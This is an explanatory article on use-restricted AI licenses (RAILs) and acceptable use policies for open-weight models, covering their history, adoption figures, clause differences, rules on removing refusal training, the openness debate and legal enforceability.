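# Responsible AI Licenses and acceptable use policies for open-weight models

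## What use-restricted licenses are and where they came from

A use-restricted license lets people use an artificial intelligence (AI) model but forbids certain uses, such as harassment, disinformation or crime. A small group of AI researchers and a patent lawyer drafted the first ones in 2018 and published them in early 2019 as Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs). Several of the best-known models of the next few years had such terms, including the image generator Stable Diffusion, Meta's Llama 2 and the early versions of Google's Gemma. Since 2025 some large developers, including DeepSeek and Google, have released newer models under ordinary open-source licenses that allow any use.

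### Why a developer loses control of published weights

The licenses matter most for open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns during training, and they are stored in files. Once a developer publishes those files, anyone can copy them, run the model on their own hardware and change it. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access through its own servers can read requests, block some of them and close an abuser's account. A developer that publishes its weights can do none of this for copies running on other people's computers, and it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

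Developers of chat models usually add refusal training, in which they train the model on examples of harmful requests until it reliably declines them. The tendency to refuse is part of the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a person who has the weights can remove it with further training, which produces an uncensored model.

An uncensored model is one kind of derivative model, which is a model someone makes from an existing one by further training, merging or compression. Most derivatives have nothing to do with safeguards. For example, people adapt a model to a new language or shrink it to fit on a laptop. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 7% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. A developer who wants to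 restrict how people use its model therefore has to consider people who use versions made by others.

### What the license adds

A license is a contract in which the owner of intellectual property lets others use it on stated conditions. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) lists its minimum parts: a licensor who holds the rights, a licensee who receives permission, the property, and the restrictions, which may concern place, time, payment or behavior. If a licensee breaks the terms, the owner can sue for breach of contract or for infringement, though lawyers dispute how well either claim would work for model weights.

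Permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use, change and redistribute a work for any purpose, with few conditions beyond keeping copyright notices in place. A RAIL adds behavioral-use clauses, which forbid specified uses, and a pass-through requirement, under which anyone who redistributes the model or a derivative must impose at least the same restrictions on the next recipient. For example, a student who fine-tunes a RAIL-licensed model and uploads the result must attach the restrictions, and so must anyone who later compresses and shares the student's version. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* made both the clauses and the pass-through requirement conditions of using the name.

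In the same document, "Open" in front of the name means that the licensor charges nothing and lets people relicense the work and its derivatives as they choose, provided they keep the use restrictions. A letter at the end shows what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for applications, M for models (as in OpenRAIL-M), S for source code. In the initiative's comparison, OpenRAIL-M matches MIT and Apache 2.0 on modification, redistribution, source code and copyright notices, and differs only in the use restrictions. Because of those restrictions, many in the open-source world deny that such models are open. Meta and Google wrote their own terms instead of using a RAIL, and put the forbidden uses in a separate acceptable use policy, but their terms also restrict use.

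### The founders' case for a middle way

The RAIL Initiative, the volunteer group behind the licenses, started from the observation that researchers who publish code or models lose all control over how others use them. Its standard example was a tool that improves cancer diagnosis but can also be used in a surveillance system. A developer could either release such a tool to everyone or withhold it, and the founders thought both choices were bad.

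Contractor and colleagues considered the alternatives to licenses. Companies had published many ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody outside the company could enforce them. Legislation was enforceable but slow. Some developers had begun to limit releases. In 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of deceptive or abusive text, and it later offered GPT-3 only through its own servers. For developers who wanted to share their work but rule out some uses, a license looked "less extreme" than withholding it.

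McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, pointed out that large companies can write custom contracts but most research teams cannot, so these teams often have to choose between releasing a model without restrictions and not releasing it. They interviewed four people who had used responsible AI licenses for prominent projects, one of whom said that licensing was "not our expertise". A ready-made license removes part of that problem. Four interviews with people who had already chosen these licenses are weak evidence about developers in general, but they fit the founders' account of why someone would want one.

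A use-restricted license had to influence strangers the developer would never meet. The threat of a lawsuit was one way to do this, but Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, put more weight on norms. Programmers widely understand and respect the terms of common open-source licenses, and he expected use restrictions, as they passed from user to user, to become a community standard in the same way. Because each person who redistributes a model becomes a licensor in turn, he also saw many potential enforcers instead of one, although none of them would have a duty to act.

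Others doubted from the start that this would stop the worst users. Clark (2019), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 135*, thought the new licenses would let developers "(slightly)" control their technology if people adopted and followed them, but that malicious actors would ignore the terms. The two views are compatible, because a norm can restrain a company or a university that cares about its reputation and have no effect on a fraudster.

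### From the first drafts to Stable Diffusion

Accounts of when the licenses originated differ by a year. McDuff and colleagues say that researchers proposed them in 2018, and the RAIL Initiative's *Announcing the RAIL License Generator* also dates the first ones to that year. But the Initiative's own timeline puts the release of the first prototypes in January 2019, and its *Responsible AI SOURCE CODE License* (2019) is dated 12 February 2019. The licenses were probably drafted in 2018 and published in 2019. According to VentureBeat's report on the launch, *RAIL debuts license agreements for the responsible use of AI*, the founders, who included researchers at Google, Microsoft and IBM, had met in an Association for Computing Machinery program and had worked out the texts with the patent lawyer Christopher Hines over "the better part of the past year".

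Those first licenses were for software. One covered end users of a finished program, and the other covered source code and restricted its use in surveillance, synthetic media, health care and crime prediction. Contractor and colleagues circulated a paper making the general argument in 2020 and published it at a conference in June 2022.

In the same month, the open research workshop BigScience released a RAIL, written with the RAIL Initiative, for its multilingual language model BLOOM. To apply the idea to a model, the drafters had to decide what counts as a derivative of its weights. They included models made by fine-tuning and by distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an old one. They left BLOOM's source code free of use restrictions because it came from earlier work under standard open-source terms.

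According to Muñoz Ferrandis, the drafters then noticed that Meta had released several models, including its language model OPT, under licenses that also looked like RAILs, and decided that the field needed names to tell these licenses apart. The RAIL Initiative published its naming rules on 18 August 2022. Eight days later it published the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, a version of the BLOOM license that anyone could attach to any model. Around the same time, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion under the CreativeML OpenRAIL, its own adaptation of the BLOOM license. Stable Diffusion was far more popular with hobbyists than BLOOM. They made thousands of variants of it, and the pass-through requirement applied to those too.

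In 2023 use restrictions spread to the leading open-weight language models, including Llama 2 and Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi. Google's Gemma and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V2 and V3 models followed in 2024. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the field's main conferences, began offering authors a RAIL in April 2023 for the code and models that go with accepted papers (AAAI, *RAIL License*, 2023).

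### How many models carry such terms

The number of models with use restrictions has kept growing, while their share has shrunk. In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues found 174,163 model repositories on Hugging Face that declared a license. RAILs covered 24.0% of them (41,700 repositories), up from 1% in September 2022 and 10% in January 2023, and were second only to Apache 2.0. Another 3,566 repositories used the Llama 2 license, which the researchers counted separately. Text-to-image models were the most common type under a RAIL because of Stable Diffusion. By downloads, RAILs ranked fourth.

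In May 2025, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues published a larger count in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*. Of the 1.7 million models they examined, almost 650,000 had licenses. They reported that 12.1% had use-restricted licenses and 61.5% had open-source licenses. These must be percentages of the licensed models, since 61.5% of 1.7 million would be over a million. That makes roughly 79,000 models with use restrictions, nearly double the figure for early 2024 but only about 5% of all the models examined.

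McDuff and colleagues present this as increasing adoption, which is true in absolute terms, but the share of licensed models that use a RAIL had halved in about sixteen months. A narrower definition cannot explain the drop, because the 2025 paper counts every license with behavioral-use clauses as a RAIL.

Counting repositories gives a hobbyist's experiment that nobody downloads the same weight as Llama. Longpre and colleagues instead weighted models by downloads, using 2,875 of the most popular models, which together made up about half of all downloads.

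| Share of downloads in the sample | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| License with an acceptable use policy | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| License allowing open use | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| No documented license | 29.5% | 31.2% |

The share of acceptable-use licenses had already fallen by 2024, when it was also 9.7%. Yet a chart caption in the same paper describes open-use licenses as declining, "mainly replaced" by licenses with acceptable use policies. That may be true if one starts before mid-2022, when use-restricted licenses were very rare, but since 2023 the share of acceptable-use licenses has fallen while that of open-use licenses has held roughly steady.

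### Moves to permissive licenses

Some of the change comes from developers who switched licenses. In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues describe several cases. Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL to an open-source license and then back to a RAIL. The Allen Institute for AI removed the behavioral-use clauses from its training dataset Dolma, which allowed it to release its OLMo models under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek V3 had behavioral-use clauses, but DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025, under the MIT license. Microsoft released its Phi models under a permissive license, along with advice to obey the law and take care in high-risk settings. Ignoring that advice does not breach the license. McDuff and colleagues suspect that developers are struggling with uncertainty about the clauses, which nobody has standardized or tested in court.

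Google's switch is the largest so far. *Gemma 4* (Google, 2026), published on 2 April, announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0. Google said that developers wanted autonomy, control and clarity, and that they could now build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". The announcement does not mention misuse. By April, people had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants. In August, *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reported a billion downloads. In December, Google added a biology model to the Gemma 4 family, which Razzaq (2026) describes in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*.

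Among the other large model families, Meta's Llama and Tencent's Hunyuan-large had behavioral-use clauses as of May 2025, while Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral's models and IBM's Granite had none. Qwen 3.5 has the same Apache 2.0 license as Gemma 4, according to *Google releases Gemma 4* by the consultancy DataNorth. Developers can change terms with each release, as DeepSeek did, so the May 2025 terms are a poor guide to the licenses of Llama or DeepSeek models in late 2026.

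These switches matter for the founders' argument, which Contractor and colleagues made when training a model like GPT-3 reportedly cost more than $10 million. Few organizations could afford to train their own, so a user who disliked the terms of a strong model had few alternatives. Today that user can download Gemma 4 or R1. Training the refusals out of Gemma 4 does not break its license if the user keeps the notices in place.

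## What the terms forbid, whom they bind, and the dispute over openness

Use-restricted licenses differ on whether a user may remove a model's refusals. Meta's terms for Llama 4, the latest Llama release, forbid it. The BigScience OpenRAIL-M allows it and forbids only certain uses of the result. Google's terms for the Gemma models before Gemma 4 are unclear because they protect "safety filters" without defining the term.

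### The forbidden uses

BigScience (2022) listed thirteen forbidden uses in an attachment to the OpenRAIL-M license. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* and Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* are separate documents that the licenses incorporate. Google reserves the right to update its policy, so it could try to change the forbidden uses for models that people have already downloaded.

All three lists prohibit illegal activity, the exploitation of minors, harassment, defamation, impersonation and harmful deception. Most countries already outlaw much of this, and for those uses the license mainly gives the licensor its own claim against the offender. The clauses matter more for uses that would otherwise be legal, and the lists differ on those.

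| | OpenRAIL-M | Llama 4 | Gemma before Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical use | No medical advice or interpretation of results | No unlicensed practice | No unlicensed practice or misleading claims of expertise |
| Military use | Not named | Forbidden | Not named |
| Sexual content | Not named, apart from the exploitation of minors | No solicitation, exploitation or illegal supply to minors | No explicit content, except for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes |
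| Machine-generated content | Users must label it | Users must not present it as human | Users must not present it as human in order to deceive |
| Automated decisions | None that are fully automated and harm a person's legal rights | Not named, but no unlawful conduct in jobs, credit or housing | None that affect rights or well-being in areas such as finance and health care |

OpenRAIL-M has clauses on profiling, policing and asylum procedures, but none on weapons, malware or critical infrastructure, all of which Meta's acceptable use policy names. A person who writes malware with an OpenRAIL-M model would breach the license mainly by violating its general ban on breaking the law.

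Some OpenRAIL-M clauses depend on intention and others on effect. Spreading false information is a breach only if the purpose is to harm others, but a use that "has the effect of" discriminating on legally protected grounds is a breach even if no one intended it. A company that screens job applicants with a model under this license could therefore break it by accident.

Developers also edit the standard list. According to the RAIL Initiative's FAQ, the version that Stability AI used for Stable Diffusion dropped two of the thirteen restrictions: the duty to label machine-generated content and the ban on impersonating people without their consent. The impersonation ban, which gives deepfakes as its example, seemed the most relevant to Stable Diffusion because the model generates images. The ban on harassment stayed and would still cover many abusive deepfakes.

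### Whether users may remove safeguards

No clause of OpenRAIL-M mentions safeguards, and BigScience listed fine-tuning and "reparametrizing" among the things a user may do. The omission makes sense because the license began as the terms for BLOOM, which had no refusal training to remove. The closest clause requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. Someone who avoids an update with better safeguards might breach that clause, but it does not stop anyone from fine-tuning the updated version.

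Meta's policy forbids any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", and any action to enable functions that Meta disabled. Refusal training is a safety measure in the ordinary sense, so publishing an uncensored Llama 4 breaches the policy even if nobody does anything harmful with it. It seems strained to argue that the policy only restricts how one may "use" Llama 4 and so doesn't apply to editing it, because that reading would leave the words "or remove" with little to cover.

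The word "intentionally" in the Llama 4 policy probably protects developers who weaken a model's refusals by accident, which can happen when they fine-tune on harmless data. Meta's policy for another model, Chameleon, had almost the same clause without that word. Meta otherwise permits fine-tuning, and its developer FAQ allows people to adapt Llama to languages it does not officially support if they follow the license and the policy.

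Google's policy forbids attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters" and intentionally making Gemma or a derivative break the policy. Engineers usually use "filter" to mean a separate program that checks prompts or outputs. If the term does not cover refusals trained into the weights, removing them does not breach the policy until someone produces forbidden content. The clause appears in a list of "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities", which suggests that Google had abusers in mind. Neither Google's clause nor Meta's has an exception for researchers who remove refusals to study how easily it can be done.

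### Passing the terms on

Under OpenRAIL-M, anyone who shares the model or a derivative must include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in whatever agreement governs it. They must also tell recipients about the restrictions, give them a copy of the license and mark the files they changed. Offering the model through a website or a programming interface counts as sharing it, and models distilled from its outputs count as derivatives.

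People who share derivatives can also add their own terms, as the RAIL Initiative explains in its notes on the license. For example, they could forbid commercial use even though the original license allows it.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* follow OpenRAIL-M closely on this point, in places almost word for word. They too cover hosted services and models trained on Gemma's outputs.

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), by contrast, people who redistribute Llama 4 must supply a copy of Meta's agreement but need not write the restrictions into an agreement of their own. The license provides that anyone who uses or distributes "any portion or element" of the Llama materials agrees to Meta's terms. Meta would then have a contract with every user, however many people had passed the files along.

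### Termination and commercial limits

Meta and Google can each end the license of a user who breaches any term, and the user must then delete the model. Google's text expressly requires the user to delete derivatives too. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" when it reasonably believes someone is violating the agreement.

BigScience reserved a similar right to restrict misuse remotely, but not a power to terminate the license for misuse. The copyright license in OpenRAIL-M is "perpetual" and "irrevocable" but also subject to the license's terms, so a violator and a licensor would probably disagree about whether misuse ends it. BigCode, an open project that trains models to write code, addressed this in a later version of OpenRAIL-M by making compliance with the restrictions a condition of the license.

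The right of remote restriction sounds stronger than it is, because in practice it helps only where the licensor hosts the model itself.

Meta's license also has limits that are unrelated to misuse. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a separate license, even for a harmless product, and Meta may refuse. People and companies based in the European Union get no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, though they may use products that others build with these models. Anyone who publishes a model trained with Llama or its outputs must put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. OpenRAIL-M and the Gemma terms have no such limit on user numbers and do not forbid commercial use.

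Meta has used other terms for its newest models. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for local use, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Two months later it released a much larger model under a new Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the license as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

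### An example with four people

Suppose Ana releases a chat model. Ben trains the refusals out of it and publishes the result. Carla compresses Ben's version so that it runs on a laptop, and reposts it. Dan uses Carla's files to build a chatbot that answers medical questions.

Ana has no duties under any of the three texts, not even to act against people who break the restrictions.

If Ana chose OpenRAIL-M, Ben may publish his uncensored model. He must put the use restrictions into his own license, tell recipients about them, pass on a copy of Ana's license, keep her notices and state that he changed the files. If she used Meta's Llama 4 terms, Ben breached them as soon as he deliberately removed the refusals, even if he gives the model the right name and attaches the right notices. Ana could end his license and require him to delete the model. Under the Gemma terms, whether he may publish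 depends on what counts as a safety filter. If he may, he has roughly the same duties as under OpenRAIL-M, plus a short notice file.

A compressed model is also a derivative, so Carla has the same duties as Ben when she shares it, even if he ignored his. Google's definition covers Gemma "regardless of the source" it came from. Meta's policy forbids both removing safeguards and facilitating their removal. Carla did not remove any herself, but she is giving more people a model without them. It is arguable whether that facilitates a removal that had already happened. If Ben posted his model with no license attached, Carla may not know about the restrictions, and a court would have to decide whether terms she never saw can bind her.

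Dan cannot build his chatbot under OpenRAIL-M, which forbids medical advice no matter who provides it. The Llama and Gemma policies forbid only unlicensed practice, so a clinic with licensed doctors might be able to run the same chatbot. Meta's policy would require the clinic to warn users of any known dangers, presumably including the missing refusals.

If Dan builds a translation app instead, all three texts permit it in principle, though under Meta's terms he would still be using a model that Ben had no right to make. OpenRAIL-M and the Gemma terms require him to bind his own users to the restrictions, most likely through his terms of service. Meta's license requires him to supply a copy of the agreement and display "Built with Llama".

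### Whether such models are open

Critics object that a model with these terms is not open, citing a principle much older than the licenses. The Free Software Foundation's definition of free software begins with the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licenses, requires that a license not discriminate against any field of endeavor. OpenRAIL-M's medical clause alone violates that requirement. Llama 4's terms also violate it, for example by banning military use.

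The rule makes it easier to combine software from different authors. Programmers routinely build products from hundreds of components, and because every open-source license allows every use, they don't have to check whether each license permits the product. They do have to check components with behavioral-use clauses, and may need to check them again if the product changes.

The licenses' defenders mostly concede the point about the name. The RAIL Initiative presents OpenRAIL as a category separate from open source. The drafters also expected confusion. The FAQ for BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* includes an entry headed "Why Open?" and another on whether the license is open source. A third covers the critics' objection, which is about why BigCode should decide which uses are appropriate.

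Meta has been less careful with the word, and for years called its Llama models open source. Some critics were pleased when it released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which dropped the use restrictions. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Willison (2026) called the change a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". Amanda Brock, who heads the open-technology group OpenUK, agreed that Muse Glimmer has a true open-source license. But in remarks quoted by Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, she denied that the model is fully open source, because Meta released the weights without the training data, code and other components.

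### Vague and incompatible clauses

Another complaint is that users cannot tell what the clauses forbid. OpenRAIL-M bans using a model to "disparage" others, which could cover a harsh restaurant review. It also bans generating information for use in asylum processes. The examples in that clause concern predicting crime or fraud, but the wording could also stop a charity from summarizing documents for an asylum seeker. Google forbids content that "may have unfair or adverse impacts on people", which might include an accurate credit report.

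Vague terms probably burden careful users most. A hospital's lawyers may reject a model because of a vague clause that a fraudster would not read. Vagueness helps the licensor by covering abuses that nobody predicted, but only if the licensor can persuade a court to read the clause that way.

Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, raised a broader doubt about what developers want from the license. They know that some people will ignore it, so they must expect a result somewhere between perfect compliance with its restrictions and the complete freedom of MIT terms, and he asked which point in that range they were aiming for. One developer could attach the license as a statement of values and another could attach the same text as a serious threat to sue, and users would not know which was intended.

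RAILs can also be incompatible with open-source licenses. The GNU General Public License, a common open-source license, does not let people who redistribute a program add further restrictions, so they cannot also impose a RAIL on the same code. BigScience avoided much of this problem by applying its restrictions to the weights but not to the accompanying code.

Combining models is harder. A model trained on outputs from both Llama and Gemma to behave like them must have a name that starts with "Llama" and must also carry Google's restrictions, including the ban on sexually explicit content. If the developer adds data from an OpenRAIL-M model for the same purpose, the ban on medical advice applies as well. New custom licenses give companies more terms to read. For example, Z.ai, a Chinese developer, lists its 2026 model *GLM-5.3* under a license named after the model.

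### Standard clauses

Defenders answer these complaints by proposing standardization. In their 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues argued that a growing variety of clauses would confuse users and weaken the licenses' effect. They proposed "standardized customization", in which developers pick clauses with agreed wording from a common set, with software to help them. They preferred this to a single fixed list because a medical model and an image generator carry different risks. The RAIL Initiative's license generator works this way, and the engineering association IEEE took up responsible AI licensing as its standard 2840.

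Developers agree that they should publish rules on use. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) traced this norm among companies that keep their weights private. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs jointly recommended publishing usage guidelines in 2022, and seven companies, including Meta and Google DeepMind, shared their policies on preventing misuse around the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But developers still word their rules differently, as Meta's and Google's lists show.

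Shared wording would help a company that has to check twenty models, and it would give courts and users one text to interpret. It would not satisfy someone who thinks developers should not prohibit any lawful use, because the shared terms would still prohibit some. It also works only if large developers adopt it, and Meta did not do so for Llama 4, nor did Google for the earlier Gemma models.

### The European Union's open-source exemption

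Under the EU's AI Act, a provider's duties depend partly on whether its model counts as open source. The Act excuses providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators, unless the model poses a systemic risk. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights under a license that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

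The European Commission interpreted this condition in its July 2025 guidelines. A license does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or imposes restrictions starting at a certain number of users. Meta's 700 million-user threshold would therefore exclude Llama 4, regardless of its acceptable use policy. The Commission is more lenient than the OSI on misuse clauses. It accepts reasonable restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

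OpenRAIL-M's clauses on exploiting minors and on discrimination seem to fit that description. Its bans on disparaging people and on all medical advice are harder to justify on those grounds, and a regulator could decide they go too far. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final word on what the Act means. For now, a developer who wants both misuse clauses and the exemption has good reason to keep the clauses few, tie them to serious harms, and leave out limits on commercial use.

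## Whether the terms can be enforced

To enforce a behavioral-use clause, a licensor has to detect the forbidden use, find out who is responsible, choose a legal claim and win a remedy worth having. Each step is difficult when the model runs on someone else's computer. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) reported that no model developer had yet sought money or an injunction (a court order to stop) for a breach of its terms. They think most such terms would be hard to enforce in court, and suspect that this is why developers have not tried.

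### Detecting misuse and finding the user

In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues called tools for tracking adherence to use restrictions "severely lacking". People who monitor open-source software rely on code scanners, manual reviews and reports from the community. A scanner may find RAIL-licensed code inside a product, but it is much less likely to reveal that the owner is using the product to harass someone. McDuff and colleagues suggested public forums for reporting violations. They expected academics and small organizations to have the most trouble tracking use themselves.

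They also thought that model fingerprints and output watermarks might eventually help. A fingerprint is a hidden trait that lets a developer recognize its model. For example, the developer can train the model to give an odd reply to a secret prompt, then try that prompt on a chatbot it suspects is using the model. If Ana gets the odd reply from Dan's medical chatbot in the earlier example, she has good evidence that Dan is running a derivative of her model, even if Ben and Carla removed her name. But she can't run this test if Dan keeps the chatbot private, and further training may have erased the fingerprint.

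A watermark is a pattern in a model's output that readers do not notice but a statistical test can find. Software generates text by picking each word from several likely ones, and a developer can make those choices follow a secret pattern. A watermark could show that a fake news story came from Ana's model, but not who requested it. Someone who has the weights can also run them with software that leaves the pattern out.

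Neither technique shows that a use was forbidden. Sometimes the use is plain to see, as when Dan's chatbot gives medical advice, but a watermarked letter looks the same whether a bank or a fraudster sent it.

Contractor and colleagues suggested that licensors could require annual audits or periodic reports where violations are hard to spot. That could work with a corporate customer, but an anonymous downloader is unlikely to report their own misuse.

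Users who operate in public are the easiest to identify. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open image models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley point out that the developers of those models did not bring the case.

### Copyright in the weights

Copyright would give a licensor the strongest claim because copying a protected work without permission is infringement, even if the copier never agreed to the license. Open-source licenses rely on this by granting permission on conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the terms of an open-source license were enforceable copyright conditions. That supports Contractor and colleagues' view that licensors could sue for infringement, but the case concerned code written by people.

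Henderson and Lemley doubt that US copyright protects model weights. The Copyright Office requires a human to have "actually formed" the expressive elements of a work. It compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client instructing a commissioned artist. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers, so Henderson and Lemley think the developers' role is at least as remote as the prompter's. They add that copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and that weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

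The most promising reply is to compare weights to compiled software. Courts protect the ones and zeros of a compiled program, although nobody typed them and hardly anyone can read them. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights.

A developer might also try to rely on copyright in something connected to the weights. Developers rarely own their training data, and US law protects a collection of data only if someone selected or arranged it creatively. The code that runs a model is probably protected, but users can run the weights with other code. A developer could train a model to memorize text that the developer owns, and then claim that copying the model copies the text. But it would be conceding that models contain copies of their training data, which is what authors suing AI companies allege.

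These are predictions about US law, not rulings, and a court could accept the comparison with compiled software. Even if it did, a licensor might not win an infringement case over misuse. US courts treat some license terms as conditions, which limit the permission to copy, and others as promises, which the owner can enforce only under contract law. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court held that breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the breach is linked to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work.

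A person who uses an unmodified model to write defamatory letters has broken a promise about behavior but has arguably not infringed any of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. BigCode's version of OpenRAIL-M makes compliance a condition of the license, which improves the licensor's position but may not connect the misuse to one of those rights. Meta's ban on removing safeguards should have a stronger connection, because removing them means modifying the weights, and the right to adapt a work belongs to its copyright owner.

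### Contract claims

Without copyright, the licensor has to show that the user agreed to a contract. US courts generally enforce terms that a user must click to accept, but are much less willing to enforce terms that are only linked somewhere on a website. The official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion require this click, but according to Henderson and Lemley, people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing.

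This is a serious problem for the pass-through requirement. If Ben accepted OpenRAIL-M and then published his version without any terms, Ana can sue Ben. She would struggle to sue Carla, who agreed to nothing, unless she had a copyright claim. Meta's license provides that anyone who uses the Llama materials agrees to its terms, but that sentence is unlikely to bind someone who never had a chance to read it. Courts have sometimes enforced restrictions against later holders of a particular copy of a program. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this helps if there is no property right in the weights for a restriction to attach to.

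A user who did agree to the terms can still argue preemption, meaning that federal copyright law overrides the contract. Contracts are a matter of state law, and the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright. It can do so even for material that copyright does not protect. The reasoning is that Congress left such material free for the public to use, and companies should not undo that choice with a form contract.

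Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court upheld a ban on commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who make it and so is not equivalent to copyright. Many courts have followed that decision. But in 2022 a different appeals court rejected a contract claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, against Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that it was trying to use its terms to control copying, which copyright law governs.

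A California judge, William Alsup, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts from its platform. Alsup objected to "a massive regime of adhesive terms" that would let X run a private copyright system over other people's writing. A developer that attaches one set of terms to millions of downloads could face a similar objection. But Alsup thought federal copyright law would not override state privacy laws, because they protect something other than control over copying.

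Henderson and Lemley think some misuse clauses could survive because they protect privacy, as a ban on impersonation does, or public safety, as a ban on malware does. They consider specific clauses like these more likely to survive than vague clauses or clauses that mainly restrict copying and competition. By this reasoning, Meta's ban on removing safeguards suits a copyright claim because it restricts modification, but if the weights have no copyright, the ban looks like an attempt to create one by contract.

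Developers probably cannot rely on other laws to enforce the terms either. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorized access to computers, and some scholars have argued that getting around a model's refusals could count as such access. Henderson and Lemley find this argument weak for open weights, since the developer has already given the user the entire model. In 2024, the Copyright Office similarly concluded that bypassing a model's guardrails does not violate the law against breaking digital locks.

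### Remedies

Suppose Ana proves that Dan broke a contract with her. Damages normally compensate the person who sues for their own loss. Ana gave her model away, so she has lost no fee. If the chatbot harmed a patient, that loss is the patient's. Her reputation may have suffered, but a court would find that harm hard to value in money. Henderson and Lemley expect the same difficulty where companies try to control what people do with a model's outputs. In the *Bright Data* case, X could not show that it was injured by the collection of posts it did not own.

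An injunction would be more useful to Ana than money, because she wants Dan to stop. But courts tend to treat money as the standard remedy for a broken contract, and are more willing to issue injunctions against copyright infringement. So whether copyright applies affects what she can win as well as whom she can sue.

Large developers can afford lawyers, so cost does not fully explain why they have not sued. Henderson and Lemley suggest a strategic reason. Many developers trained their models on text collected from websites, sometimes against those websites' terms. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce such terms strictly would give the websites a precedent to use against it, while a loss could weaken the developer's other contracts.

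### The record of enforcement

Companies that keep their weights private enforce their terms. OpenAI, for example, banned the account of a developer who had built a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A company that has released its weights can only send letters, ask websites to remove files, or sue.

Meta tried takedown requests in 2023 after its first LLaMA models leaked. On 24 February, it offered the models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial license. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, and users began hosting copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Two US senators later complained to Meta that its vetting had been minimal, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

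In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl. The notice alleged that most copies of the repository also infringed, so GitHub applied it to all 403 repositories in the network. The process was quick and did not require a judge. But the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright. GitHub then restored the material, and Meta apparently took no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*.

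Under the US takedown procedure, a host can restore material after a counter-notice unless the person who complained goes to court. Meta would therefore have had to sue, and probably to defend its claim to own copyright in the weights. It chose not to, so whether it owns that copyright remains open. The dispute was also about unauthorized distribution, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat a clause against harassment or fraud.

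The second case involved a forbidden use. In November 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six researchers, some of them at institutes under the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science. The six had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool meant to process intelligence and support operational decisions. The report calls the model Llama 2 but gives the release date of the first LLaMA, so it is unclear which version's terms applied. Two researchers at a state aviation company had also described using Llama 2 to train electronic warfare strategies.

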